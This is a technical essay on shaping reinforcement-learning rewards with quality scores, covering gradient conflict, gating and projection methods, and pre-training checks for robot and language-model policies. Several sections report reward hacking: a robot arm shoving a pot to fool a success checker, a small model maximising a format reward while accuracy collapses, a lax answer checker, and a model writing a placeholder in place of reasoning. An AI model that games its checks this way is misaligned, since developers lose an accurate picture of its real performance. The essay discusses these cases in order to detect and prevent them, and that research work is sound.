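The table shows four of the methods applied to two of the groups of eight used above, with $\lambda = 0.2$. CoRPO's threshold is 1, and the GDPO figures leave out the final rescaling.

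| Method | Grazing success among seven flawless ones | Clean failure beside one careless success and six rough failures |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −2.65 | +0.15 |
| RLOO | −0.002 | +0.06 |
| GDPO | −0.53 | +0.15 |
| CoRPO | −0.002 | −0.80 |

For a score in physical units, such as the force of a collision, RLOO with a weight of at most $1/(G-1)$ is probably the best starting point, because a graze then lowers the advantage much less than a slam does. Ranks would remove that difference, since a graze and a slam can each lower an attempt by one place. Ranks make more sense when the scores come from a judge that usually orders answers correctly but can't reliably measure how much better one is than another.

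## Checking that the combined update still raises the success rate

RLOO's average update follows $\nabla J + \lambda\nabla Q$. Write $g_J$ and $g_Q$ for the two gradients. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes the parameters by $\eta(g_J + \lambda g_Q)$ and changes the success rate, to first order, by

$$J(\theta_{\text{new}}) - J(\theta) \approx \eta\big(\|g_J\|^2 + \lambda\,\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle\big).$$

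The first term is the gain from training on success alone. The second is the side effect of training on quality, which can be positive or negative.

The simplest condition, Proposition 2 in Deng and colleagues, is that the gradients align ($\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle \ge 0$). The step then gains at least $\eta\|g_J\|^2$ in success and at least $\eta\lambda\|g_Q\|^2$ in quality.

Alignment is more than the success rate needs. If the gradients conflict, the step still raises $J$ as long as

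$$\lambda < \frac{\|g_J\|^2}{|\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle|} = \frac{\|g_J\|}{\|g_Q\|\,|\cos\varphi|},$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The limit therefore depends on their relative lengths as well as their directions. If $g_Q$ is ten times as long as $g_J$ and the cosine is −0.5, the weight must stay below 0.2.

This limit changes at every update and tends to tighten late in training, because $g_J$ shrinks as the success rate levels off, while $g_Q$ may not. Deng and colleagues tried lowering the weight over time, which a tightening limit seems to favor. This made no difference at starting weights of 0.2 and 0.5. At 0.9, training reached its target about 2,000 attempts sooner but showed no clear advantage over the whole run. Conflict between the gradients probably wasn't holding back learning on those tasks.

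The condition also relies on a first-order approximation, whose error grows with $\eta^2\|g_J + \lambda g_Q\|^2$. A large quality gradient therefore requires smaller steps even when the two gradients agree in direction.

### What success dominance guarantees on one prompt

For a single prompt with no randomness, one kind of update connects success dominance, which compares finished attempts, with the ascent condition, which compares gradients.

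Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for every possible answer, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. An ordinary gradient step changes each logit by the answer's advantage times its probability. A natural gradient step corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, and changes each logit by the advantage alone. If $\bar R$ is the average reward under the current policy, the new probabilities are

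$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \approx \pi(\tau)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(R(\tau) - \bar R)\big].$$

Adding up the changes for all the successes gives

$$J_{\text{new}} - J \approx \eta\sum_\tau \pi(\tau)\,y(\tau)\,(R(\tau) - \bar R) = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(y, R) = \eta\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,q)\big].$$

Let $p$ be the success rate on this prompt, and $\Delta$ the mean quality of successes minus the mean quality of failures. Then $\mathrm{Var}(y) = p(1-p)$ and $\mathrm{Cov}(y,q) = p(1-p)\Delta$, so

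$$J_{\text{new}} - J \approx \eta\,p(1-p)\,(1 + \lambda\Delta).$$

Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, $\Delta$ can't be below −1. With $\lambda < 1$, the last factor is therefore always positive, so every small natural-gradient step raises the success rate unless it is already 0 or 1. If failures score higher than successes on average, progress slows but doesn't reverse. For example, a gap of 0.5 with $\lambda = 0.2$ makes each step 10% less effective. With the success-only reward, the factor is 1 plus $\lambda$ times the mean quality of successes, so the score never slows progress.

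The result also holds for text written one word at a time, if the policy has a separate logit for each possible next word after each possible beginning of the text. If the word choices are the only source of randomness, the covariance is exactly the sum of contributions from the individual choices.

It fails when outcomes depend on luck, because whether $J$ rises then depends on the covariance across methods between success rate and expected reward. For methods A and B, the update favors whichever has the higher expected reward, so $J$ rises only if $\lambda$ is below 0.071, the same limit below which A stays the best policy.

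Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same dependence on covariance in a different training method, which trains the policy to imitate only the attempts that succeeded. If the method selects attempts using a proxy for success, the one-step gain in real success at each state is proportional to the correlation between the actions' true and proxy advantages under the current policy, so real success falls when that correlation is negative.

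Russo's example is a choice among 100 options. One is reliable, with an average reward of 0.9, while the others average 0.5 and vary widely. Keeping only attempts above a fairly high reward threshold picks out the reliable option faster than an unbiased filter. Raising the threshold further makes the filter select volatile options that occasionally score near 1, and average reward falls.

A developer could use this method with the shaped reward by keeping each attempt with probability $R/(1+\lambda)$, following Russo's way of turning graded rewards into pass-or-fail ones. On one prompt without chance, exact imitation changes the success rate to

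$$p_{\text{new}} = p\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{success}]}{\mathbb{E}[R]},$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $\lambda < 1$ and both outcomes occur.

### A rare success and a common clean failure

Ordinary gradient steps don't have this guarantee. Suppose a policy chooses among three answers to one prompt, with no chance involved.

| Answer | Probability | $y$ | $q$ | Entry in $g_J$ | Entry in $g_Q$ |
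|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough success | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.006 |
| Clean failure | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | −0.0060 | 0.240 |
| Rough failure | 0.39 | 0 | 0 | −0.0039 | −0.234 |

Each gradient entry is the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average score. This gives $\|g_J\|^2 \approx 0.000149$ and $\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle \approx -0.000587$, so the combined update lowers the success rate when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.25.

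With $\lambda = 0.2$, the success rate still rises, but at about a fifth of the speed of success-only training. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it falls about as fast as success-only training would raise it, even though the success scores 1 and the best failure only 0.5. The gradients are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.14, but $g_Q$ is 27 times as long as $g_J$, so even this slight opposition can slow or reverse the rise.

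Ordinary gradient steps multiply each answer's advantage by its probability, so the logits of common answers move much further than those of rare ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the success's logit rises by 0.007 per unit of step size and the clean failure's by 0.114. The rough failure's logit falls by 0.121, but that frees too little probability to offset the clean failure's gain, so the success becomes less likely even though its logit rises. A natural-gradient step from the same starting point raises the success rate at 70% of the speed it would have with $\lambda = 0$.

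The best policy under the shaped reward is still to give the correct answer every time. Exact gradient steps would eventually get there, because once the rough failure has almost disappeared, the remaining choice is between a success scoring 1 and a failure scoring 0.5. But by a rough numerical calculation, the success rate first drops from 1% to about 0.2%. At that rate, a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time, compared with 8% at the start, so training on samples may stop sampling the correct answer long before the recovery. The drop is a separate problem from the sign flips in small groups, because it occurs even with exact values for both gradients.

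This can happen only when there are at least three answers, because with two, both kinds of step favor the higher-scoring one. Language models choose among a vast number of answers, and a hard question with a rare correct answer and many tidy wrong ones is much like the example.

### How much correlation is enough

Neither gradient is easy to measure in a large network, so Deng and colleagues look for a condition based on correlation. Their Proposition 1 covers one softmax decision among several actions. Let $u_k$ and $v_k$ be the success and quality values of action $k$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them when the policy picks the action. The gradients align if

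$$\rho \ge \frac{\kappa - 1}{\kappa + 1},$$

where $\kappa \ge 1$ measures how unevenly the policy spreads its probability.

The threshold is needed because correlation and the inner product weight the actions differently:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u,v) = \sum_k \pi_k\,(u_k - \bar u)(v_k - \bar v), \qquad \langle g_J, g_Q\rangle = \sum_k \pi_k^2\,(u_k - \bar u)(v_k - \bar v).$$

If every action is equally likely, the two sums always have the same sign, $\kappa$ is 1, and any non-negative correlation is enough. Otherwise, squaring the probabilities gives common actions extra influence, so agreement among rare actions may not offset conflict among common ones.

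$\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the diagonal matrix of action probabilities, restricted to directions orthogonal to the vector of their square roots. For a policy with probabilities 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, Deng and colleagues give $\kappa \approx 2.9$ and a required correlation of about 0.49. They conclude that this threshold approaches 1 only when the policy is extremely concentrated, which training methods discourage by sampling at a high enough temperature and by letting the probability of rare actions grow faster.

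That example is unusually favorable because its two rare actions are equally rare. With probabilities of 0.97, 0.029 and 0.001, the policy is just as concentrated on its first choice, but $\kappa$ is about 38 and the required correlation is 0.95. The policy in the three-answer example isn't very concentrated, yet it has $\kappa \approx 32$ and would need a correlation of 0.94, while its actual correlation is −0.12.

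More actions make this worse. Deng and colleagues' robot policy picks each component of a movement from 256 values. In general, $\kappa$ is at least the second-highest probability divided by the second-lowest. If those are 0.1 and 0.00001, $\kappa$ is at least 10,000 and the proposition requires a correlation above 0.9998. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the gradients may well align at much lower correlations. However, we can seldom use the proposition to confirm it.

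### What a measured correlation can hide

Deng and colleagues propose measuring the correlation between quality and success over many attempts at different scenes. The covariance behind it has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(q,y) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(q,y \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(\bar q(x),\, \bar y(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the scene and $\bar q(x)$ and $\bar y(x)$ are the average quality and success rate in it. They regard the second part as useful because it stays positive even when every attempt at a given scene has the same outcome. But it may only reflect that uncluttered scenes are both easier to solve and easier to solve cleanly. The policy can't choose its scenes, so this says little about what happens when the policy changes.

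Suppose there are two equally common scenes, and the arm uses a fast or a gentle method equally often in each.

| Scene | Method | Success rate | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fast | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Easy | Gentle | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Hard | Fast | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| Hard | Gentle | 0.15 | 0.3 |

Across all attempts, quality and success have a correlation of 0.72. But in both scenes, the gentler method succeeds less often, so the quality and success gradients conflict. If the policy chooses separately in each scene, the average success rate rises only when $\lambda$ is below one third. The limit is 0.5 in the easy scene and 0.25 in the hard one, so at $\lambda = 0.3$ the average success rate rises even though the rate in the hard scene falls.

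Comparing attempts at the same scene removes the effect of difficulty. Deng and colleagues also do this and find that successes are usually cleaner than failures. Luck can still make the comparison misleading. Suppose a fumbled can always causes a hard knock, so every failure has a quality of 0. Method A succeeds 90% of the time, and its successes have a quality of 0.6. Method B succeeds 85% of the time, and its successes have a quality of 0.9. If the arm uses both equally often, successes average 0.75 higher in quality than failures. But B has the higher mean quality over all attempts, at 0.765 against 0.54, so training on quality pushes the policy toward B and lowers its success rate. The gap between successes and failures is large because fumbling causes knocks, whereas the gradients depend on which method the policy picks.

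Because a neural network's decisions share parameters, changing one decision changes others, and the inner product of the full gradients includes all of these effects. Alignment at each decision therefore doesn't guarantee alignment overall. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that Proposition 1 doesn't extend to whole trajectories and that checking alignment in their full model would take gradients from many batches, so they keep it as an assumption. Their successful training runs are consistent with alignment, but a run can also succeed if the gradients conflict mildly and the weight is small enough.

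They also use the assumption to argue that groups rescued by the quality score still help the success rate, because $g_Q$ aligns with $g_J$. But $g_Q$ is an average over all scenes, so this alignment only means that the quality gradients help success on average. The gradients from the scenes that produce rescued groups could still oppose $g_J$.

### Gating and projecting the quality gradient

A developer who doesn't want to assume alignment can check it during training and change the update when the gradients conflict. Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, use the auxiliary gradient only when it agrees with the main one. For success and quality, the update direction is

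$$g = \begin{cases} g_J + \lambda g_Q & \text{if } \langle g_J, g_Q\rangle \ge 0,\\ g_J & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A second version multiplies $g_Q$ by the cosine when the cosine is positive and by zero otherwise. Either way, the first-order gain in success is at least $\eta\|g_J\|^2$. Du and colleagues prove that training with small enough steps converges to a local optimum of the main task, though possibly more slowly than without the auxiliary gradient.

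One test of the gate used 1,000 small mazes. The auxiliary task was to imitate a teacher trained on a maze with rewards of 5 and 10. All the 10s were then removed, so the teacher's advice was useful for getting around but often led to a reward that no longer existed. After 10,000 steps, a learner trained on reward alone earned slightly more than 1 point per attempt, and one that added the teacher's gradient without the gate earned 1. The gated learner earned 3, and it reached the level of reward-only training in a third of the steps.

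But when the teacher was perfect, the gate did worse than simple addition, because noise in the gradients made it reject good advice. The gate can also block too little. In an image-recognition test with an unhelpful auxiliary task, it didn't start blocking the interference until around step 15,000. In a test on handwritten digits, where the auxiliary task used digits rotated by 135 degrees, the error rate was 2.11% without the auxiliary task, 2.50% when it was simply added and 2.37% with the gate. The gate's improvement over simple addition is no larger than the variation between runs, and its error rate is still higher than without the auxiliary task by about twice that variation. The gate therefore seems to prevent only part of the harm.

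Policy gradient estimates are especially noisy, and estimating $g_J$ and $g_Q$ from the same attempts also biases their measured inner product. Each attempt's random contribution enters both estimates, so the measured inner product tends to follow the correlation between $y$ and $q$ within the sample, including the part due to chance. Estimating $g_J$ from half of the attempts and $g_Q$ from the other half avoids this bias.

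The gate is also stricter than the exact condition requires, since a small conflict can be harmless at a small weight. The exact condition suggests a softer rule, derived here and not taken from a paper. When the gradients conflict, use the weight

$$\lambda_t = \min\left(\lambda,\; c\,\frac{\|g_J\|^2}{|\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle|}\right), \qquad 0 < c < 1.$$

Each step then keeps at least a fraction $1-c$ of the success-only gain. With $c = 0.5$, the three-answer example would get a weight of 0.127 instead of 0.2.

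Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, remove only the conflicting part of each gradient. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), replaces two conflicting gradients with

$$g_J' = g_J - \frac{\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle}{\|g_Q\|^2}\,g_Q, \qquad g_Q' = g_Q - \frac{\langle g_J, g_Q\rangle}{\|g_J\|^2}\,g_J,$$

and follows $g_J' + \lambda g_Q'$. Since $g_Q'$ is perpendicular to $g_J$, the quality term has no first-order effect on success. The projection of $g_J$ itself costs a little, so the gain is $\eta\|g_J\|^2(1 - \cos^2\varphi)$. In the three-answer example that is 98% of the success-only gain, compared with 21% for simple addition at $\lambda = 0.2$.

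PCGrad treats all objectives as equally important, which isn't ideal when one of them is success. Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step, it converges either to the optimum of their sum or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed, so both projections are zero and the update vanishes. They expect the second outcome to be rare because gradients from samples are noisy. But when the only choice is between methods A and B, the gradients are exactly opposed everywhere, so exact PCGrad steps would leave the policy at whatever mixture it started with, while gating would move it to A.

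Projecting only the quality gradient and leaving $g_J$ unchanged avoids the stall. The success rate keeps its full first-order gain. In the three-answer example at $\lambda = 0.2$, this method keeps 98% of the quality gain from simple addition, whereas gating would lose all of it. This one-sided projection is probably the better choice when quality is meant to be secondary to success.

Researchers disagree about how much any of this helps in practice. Yu and colleagues reported an improvement of more than 30 percentage points in multi-task reinforcement learning. They attribute the benefit to cases where conflicting gradients also differ greatly in size and the loss curves sharply, so that a step improves one task less than expected and harms the other more. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes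 its convergence hard to analyze. With several objectives, PCGrad also relies on applying the projections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be right.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compares PCGrad and similar methods with simply adding the losses. On common supervised and reinforcement learning benchmarks, none of these methods consistently did better than simple addition with standard regularization and stabilization. The paper suggests that they work partly by reducing overfitting. Several earlier papers had reported results on validation data, which made overfitting easier to miss.

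Those benchmarks measure performance across tasks that all matter, so they don't show whether projection can keep a secondary objective from interfering with the main one. But they do show that simple addition with a well-chosen weight is the sensible baseline. Kurin and colleagues also object to the computation needed for a separate gradient for every task. That matters less for a robot with two scores, because simulating the attempts took 8 to 12 of the 12 to 16 hours in each of Deng and colleagues' runs.

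### When agreement depends on the outcome

In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured gradient cosines in language models trained simultaneously on the usual reward for a correct answer and on distillation, which trains a model to match a teacher's word probabilities. The teacher was a frozen copy of the same model that could see the correct solution. Distillation doesn't score the quality of a whole attempt, but like a quality score, it adds a second objective to success.

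Across 208 answers from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, all from groups that contained both right and wrong answers, the average cosine between the reward and distillation gradients was +0.08. It was +0.14 on wrong answers and −0.11 on right answers, so distillation tended to support the reward update on wrong answers and oppose it on right ones. A likely reason for the opposition is that the reward reinforces every word of a correct answer, including parts the teacher would have worded differently.

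The balance could therefore change as a model improves. Three quarters of the answers in this sample were wrong. If the two cosines stayed the same, their average across answers would turn negative once about 56% of answers were right. This estimate is rough because the effect on training also depends on the lengths of the gradients, but a check made early in training can become outdated.

The gradients opposed each other on 57% of the wrong answers when the teacher's advice came from the text of the reference solutions, compared with 16% when the teacher judged the model's own answers.

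Averages can also hide conflict within an answer. Across several Qwen models and datasets, the cosine between the two full gradients averaged −0.009, but the teacher's contribution opposed the reward's at about 41% of word positions. Jiang and colleagues therefore gated the teacher's signal at each position. M3-Select drops it wherever the two signals conflict, and M3-Soft reduces it gradually. Both methods also rescale the two signals so that neither dominates.

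In runs of 500 steps on GSM8K, reward-only training and simple mixing both collapsed on all three models tested, while the gated methods stayed stable. The design doesn't separate the effect of the gates from that of the rescaling. M3-Soft matched or beat the best alternative in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but Jiang and colleagues picked the runs and settings by their test accuracy and call some of the narrow wins parity. M3-Select did badly in places, scoring 27.5% on one science benchmark against 73.2% for reward-only training.

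One test doesn't fit the explanation based on gradient conflict. After a single update on 30 correct answers, the reward alone and the teacher alone each raised the probability of the words at conflicting positions, but the mixed signal lowered it. To first order, combining two updates that each raise a probability can't lower it, so the drop must have come from something else, such as the size of the step or the way the optimizer rescales gradients.

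The collapses also show the limits of the ascent condition. In the mixed runs, the reward gradient was on average between 1,400 and 12,700 times as long as the distillation gradient. With equal weights, the distillation gradient can reverse first-order progress on the reward only if it is longer than the reward gradient. By this measure almost every update should have helped, yet on the 1.7-billion-parameter model the mixed run collapsed at step 221, while reward-only training lasted until step 412. The averages leave out steps on which all answers in each group earned the same reward. On those steps the reward gradient is zero, so only the teacher's distillation signal updates the model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this can let a collapse continue once the answers have become too uniform.

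## Testing a shaped reward before and during training

A developer can find many of the problems with a quality score by scoring attempts from the starting policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Other problems appear only once training begins, and the developer needs comparison runs to find them.

Deng and colleagues ran most of these tests on their robot policies. They used four tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots that varies the clutter, lighting, table height and instruction wording between scenes. The tasks were Lift Pot, Move Can Pot, Handover Block (passing a block from one arm to the other) and Beat Block Hammer (hitting a block with a hammer).

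### Scoring attempts from the starting policy

The developer should collect several attempts at each task instance, compute $y$ and $q$ for each attempt, and look at the range of $q$ first. Whether success dominance holds depends on the lowest and highest values $q$ could return. The values in the sample show whether $q$ can distinguish attempts. If nearly all of them are 1, or nearly all are 0, $q$ will seldom differ between two attempts with the same outcome.

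Deng and colleagues set the cut-offs for all four tasks this way, choosing 6 newton-seconds for Move Can Pot, 10 for Lift Pot and 3 for the other two. One of their smoothness scores, the average number of times the joints reverse direction, needed a cut-off near the median because a looser one would have given almost every attempt a high score. Another counts the reversals of the jerkiest joint. On Move Can Pot and Beat Block Hammer, they subtracted 12 reversals from that count before scoring it, to avoid penalizing movements the task requires, such as changing direction to swing a hammer. The exact cut-off may not matter much, since lowering it from 10 newton-seconds to 3 on Lift Pot left the learning curves about the same.

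If a model supplies the score, the developer can check its output against real measurements where those exist. Deng and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, to judge whether the robot had hit anything it shouldn't have, and compared the results with the simulator's contact log. The model correctly classified 142 of 148 clean attempts but only 60 of 108 attempts with collisions, so the other 48 received the full score. Training with the model's scores still reduced the number of simulated attempts needed on Lift Pot by 38%, compared with 56% for scores based on the contact log.

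Scoring the same attempt more than once is also useful. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model check mathematical solutions against a list of criteria. When they repeated this ten times for each of ten solutions, the verdicts agreed with each other 98% of the time. Agreement with human annotators was lower, at 89%, so averaging repeated verdicts would not have removed most of the model's errors.

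### Comparing successes and failures

The next check is whether successes have higher quality than failures at the same task instance. Deng and colleagues ran 56 attempts in each of 256 scenes for every task. In each scene that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the mean quality of the failures from that of the successes. The average gap in the contact score was about 0.45 for Move Can Pot, 0.55 for Lift Pot, 0.85 for Beat Block Hammer and 0.87 for Handover Block. Successes had the higher mean quality in 89.5% to 100% of these scenes, depending on the task.

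These gaps are large, but they were measured after reinforcement learning, using the most successful saved version of the policy for each task. A developer choosing a score needs to know how quality and success are related when training begins, which these gaps don't show. They also don't necessarily show that a gentler method succeeds more often, because failing can itself cause knocks, as with the fumbled can.

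A developer can partly get around this by grouping attempts by a choice the policy made early on, such as which arm to use or how fast to approach. Comparing each group's success rate and mean quality would show a trade-off like the one between methods A and B.

Another test is to sample several attempts at each instance, keep the one with the highest $q$, and check whether the kept attempts succeed more often than randomly chosen ones. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports this test for a score that rates a language model's reasoning on confidence, relevance and coherence. Confidence is based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Relevance measures how well the reasoning fits the question, any supporting documents and the answer. Coherence is a rating from a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage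 of chosen answers that were correct on RewardBench 2, a set of tasks in which the model compares responses.

| Model | Random choice | Confidence | Relevance | Coherence | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 | 78.6 | 78.6 |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 83.2 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 85.7 |

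Nearly all of the improvement came from coherence. Confidence did slightly worse than chance on all three models, which a developer who tested only the weighted sum would have missed. On Qwen3-8B, the weighted sum beat random choice by less than one point, so a score that is useful for one model may barely help with another.

Selection takes less compute than training and gives a preview of it, because both favor attempts with high scores. But selection can only choose among behaviors the starting policy already shows, so it won't reveal a trick that the policy learns later.

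### Scoring a policy that does nothing

Some tricks are easy to guess, and the developer can score them directly. For a robot, the obvious one is to stay still, which earns the maximum score for both smoothness and contact. Deng and colleagues don't report this test.

Let $J_0$ and $Q_0$ be the starting policy's success rate and mean quality, and let $q_{\text{idle}}$ be the idle policy's quality. If the idle policy never succeeds and has the higher quality, the starting policy earns more of the additive reward only if

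$$\lambda < \frac{J_0}{q_{\text{idle}} - Q_0}.$$

A policy that succeeds 30% of the time with a mean quality of 0.5 earns more reward than a motionless arm at any quality weight below 0.6. The developer should repeat the calculation for the hardest scenes, where $J_0$ is much smaller.

For a language model, the trivial policies include a blank answer, a refusal, filler text and a copy of the question. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) score whether reasoning is sufficient by itself. A second model, the verifier, reads the reasoning with the final answer deleted and tries to infer that answer, once with the question in view and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if the verifier reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise.

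The verifier's instructions are to output "no answer found" if it can't follow the reasoning. If the reasoning is blank, it might output that both times, and the printed formula gives two identical outputs a score of 1. This probably didn't happen often in the experiments, since vague reasoning scored close to 0, but scoring a few dozen responses with blank reasoning would show how often it does.

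Copying the question into the reasoning would also defeat the score, because the verifier's input would contain the question both times. To check for this, Yu and colleagues built a stricter score that first deletes any paraphrase of the question, and used it only for evaluation. Training on the ordinary score raised the stricter one too, so the models weren't just repeating the question.

### Control runs

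Once training begins, the developer needs a control run with $\lambda = 0$ that is otherwise identical. Deng and colleagues trained two controls because their method changes both the reward and how advantages are computed. One used the success reward with GRPO, the usual combination, and the other used it with RLOO. Comparing the RLOO control with the full method isolates the effect of the quality score. All runs on a task started from the same trained model.

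They also counted every simulated attempt, including those the algorithm discarded. Each update used 512 attempts regardless of the reward, so comparing rewards by number of updates would not have shown the reduction in simulated attempts from discarding fewer groups.

One training run per reward isn't enough to compare rewards reliably. In five success-only runs on Lift Pot, the best success rate during training ranged from 60.6% to 64.8%. With that much variation, the smallest difference between averages that five runs per reward can detect is about two percentage points. The five peaks average 63.6%, but they occurred at different points, between steps 29 and 49, so the average learning curve never gets that high. A developer who compares one method's peaks with another method's average curve will therefore overestimate the first method's advantage.

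The developer also needs a run with a random score, which breaks ties as well as a real one but contains no information about the attempt. Deng and colleagues ran this control at every weight. The next table shows how many fewer attempts each version needed to match the success-only run, with success discounted for unwanted contacts. Brackets show the gain in quality at that point, on a scale of 0 to 100.

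| Weight | Random, Lift Pot | Random, Move Can Pot | Quality, Lift Pot | Quality, Move Can Pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | never matched | 24% (+1) | 56% (+11) | 41% (+7) |
| 0.5 | never matched | 33% (0) | 49% (+14) | 48% (+10) |
| 0.9 | never matched | never matched | 45% (+15) | 41% (+13) |
| 1 | never matched | never matched | 25% (+14) | 3% (+16) |
| 2 | never matched | never matched | 53% (+26) | never matched |

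On Move Can Pot, random numbers with a weight of 0.2 reduced the number of attempts needed by 24%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the random numbers let the algorithm learn from groups in which every attempt failed. The cap on how far one update can move the policy may then make those updates reinforce actions the policy already favors. The benefit faded as the success rate approached one half, where most groups already contain both successes and failures.

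Part of the 41% saving may therefore be unrelated to gentle handling. The quality score saved about 22% on Move Can Pot when compared with the random-score run rather than the success-only run, at weights of both 0.2 and 0.5. Random scores barely changed the quality of the attempts, so they do not account for the improvement in handling.

Lift Pot trained well with a weight of 2, although the rule is to keep the weight below 1. At that weight, a gentle failure can score 2 and a rough success only 1, yet training needed 53% fewer attempts and produced the largest gain in quality. This doesn't contradict the theory, because success dominance is a safeguard that some tasks don't need. However, the earlier tests wouldn't have identified which task could do without it. Successes were cleaner than failures by similar margins on both tasks, 0.55 on Lift Pot and 0.45 on Move Can Pot, but on Move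 Can Pot a weight of 2 never matched the success-only run.

Deng and colleagues also compared the two ways of computing advantages, using the same reward and a weight of 0.2. GRPO's division by the standard deviation made training less stable than it was with RLOO, and it made the savings smaller and less consistent. This is expected if the division cancels the weight in same-outcome groups.

### What to record during training

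The shaped reward shouldn't be the main measure of progress, because it can rise while the policy gets worse at the task. If success falls from 65% to 60% and mean quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a reward that adds quality with a weight of 0.2 rises from 0.75 to 0.76. A separate plot of the success rate shows the drop, and splitting it into easy and hard instances also shows whether the policy has stopped attempting the hard ones.

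Keeping one measure of quality out of the reward helps check whether training on another measure improved quality overall. Deng and colleagues trained on the hardest single knock but also recorded the total impulse of all unwanted contacts. A policy could have softened its hardest knock by replacing one slam with many small bumps, but the total impulse also fell, so this probably didn't happen.

Even the raw success rate can be misleading. RL-ZVP rewards or penalizes attempts according to the network's uncertainty. On Move Can Pot, it reached a higher success rate than the policy trained with the contact score, but many of its successes were shoves.

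### A shortcut that counts as success

The policy can cheat by shoving the pot because the checker tests only where the objects end up. Deng and colleagues traced this behavior to scenes with the can on the left. The left arm should pick up the can, but the policy sometimes repeated a movement it had learned for the right arm and hit the pot in between. In simulation, the pot slid far enough for the attempt to pass.

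Success dominance ranks every attempt the checker accepts above every attempt it rejects, even when the checker is wrong. A hard shove that the checker accepts has $q = 0$ and scores 1, while an honest attempt that drops the can but touches nothing else scores 0.2. The shaped reward therefore still ranks cheating far above honest failure.

The contact score helps only by making a clean success worth more than a shove. Suppose a shove passes the checker 90% of the time, always with $q = 0$, and lifting the can never touches anything else. With a weight of 0.2, lifting earns more than shoving if it succeeds more than 70% of the time. The threshold is 75% with the success-only score and 90% with the outcome reward alone. If the arm can't yet lift the can reliably in left-hand scenes, the shove earns more under all three rewards.

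The contact score was enough to make shoving rare on Move Can Pot, but once a developer knows about a shortcut, it's better to fix the checker. The checker could give a score of 0 instead of 1 to any attempt that moves the pot by 10 centimeters, the limit Deng and colleagues used to count the cheats. The contact score is more useful against shortcuts that nobody has noticed yet, if they involve hitting something.

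The trials on a physical arm tested for this shortcut rather than measuring overall performance. In every trial, the can started to the left of the pot, where the shove was most likely.

| Result in 25 trials | Success reward only | RL-ZVP | With contact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean successes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shove-cheats | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Deng and colleagues are right to be cautious about the difference between six clean successes and four. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 73% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The difference between five shoves and none is stronger evidence, since one at least that large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the policies were equally likely to shove. However, each column describes a single trained policy, picked because it shoved often in simulation, so more trials with the same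 three policies wouldn't show how often the training methods produce such policies.

### When format is the only reward

In one small open experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, was trained on 100 school-level mathematics problems without an outcome reward. It received 1 if its answer appeared inside the requested tags and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, the share of answers in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. A developer tracking only the reward would have missed the fall in accuracy. No condition on the weight could have prevented it, because the reward did not include correctness.

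A second run weighted correctness at 0.7 and format at 0.3, so every accepted answer scores higher than every rejected one. Format compliance rose from 0.390 to 0.838, and accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325. With a reward for correctness alone, accuracy reached 0.335, but format compliance fell to 0.062. Adding the format score therefore lowered accuracy little, if at all. These were single runs of a very small model, so a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful.

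The experiment also included an audit of the correctness reward, which accepted an answer if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Of 500 answers from the untrained model, this rule accepted 192, but the model's final answer was wrong in 57 of those (about 30%). The accuracy figures come from a stricter rule, which takes the last number in the text as the answer. Using a separate rule to measure success is a sensible precaution because a model can learn to exploit the one in the reward.

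### Scores for reasoning

Most quality scores for language models now assess the reasoning that leads to the answer, which outcome rewards do not measure. When Yu and colleagues rewarded models only for right answers, Llama-3.2-3B learned to write just "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions, before its answers to a type of logic puzzle.

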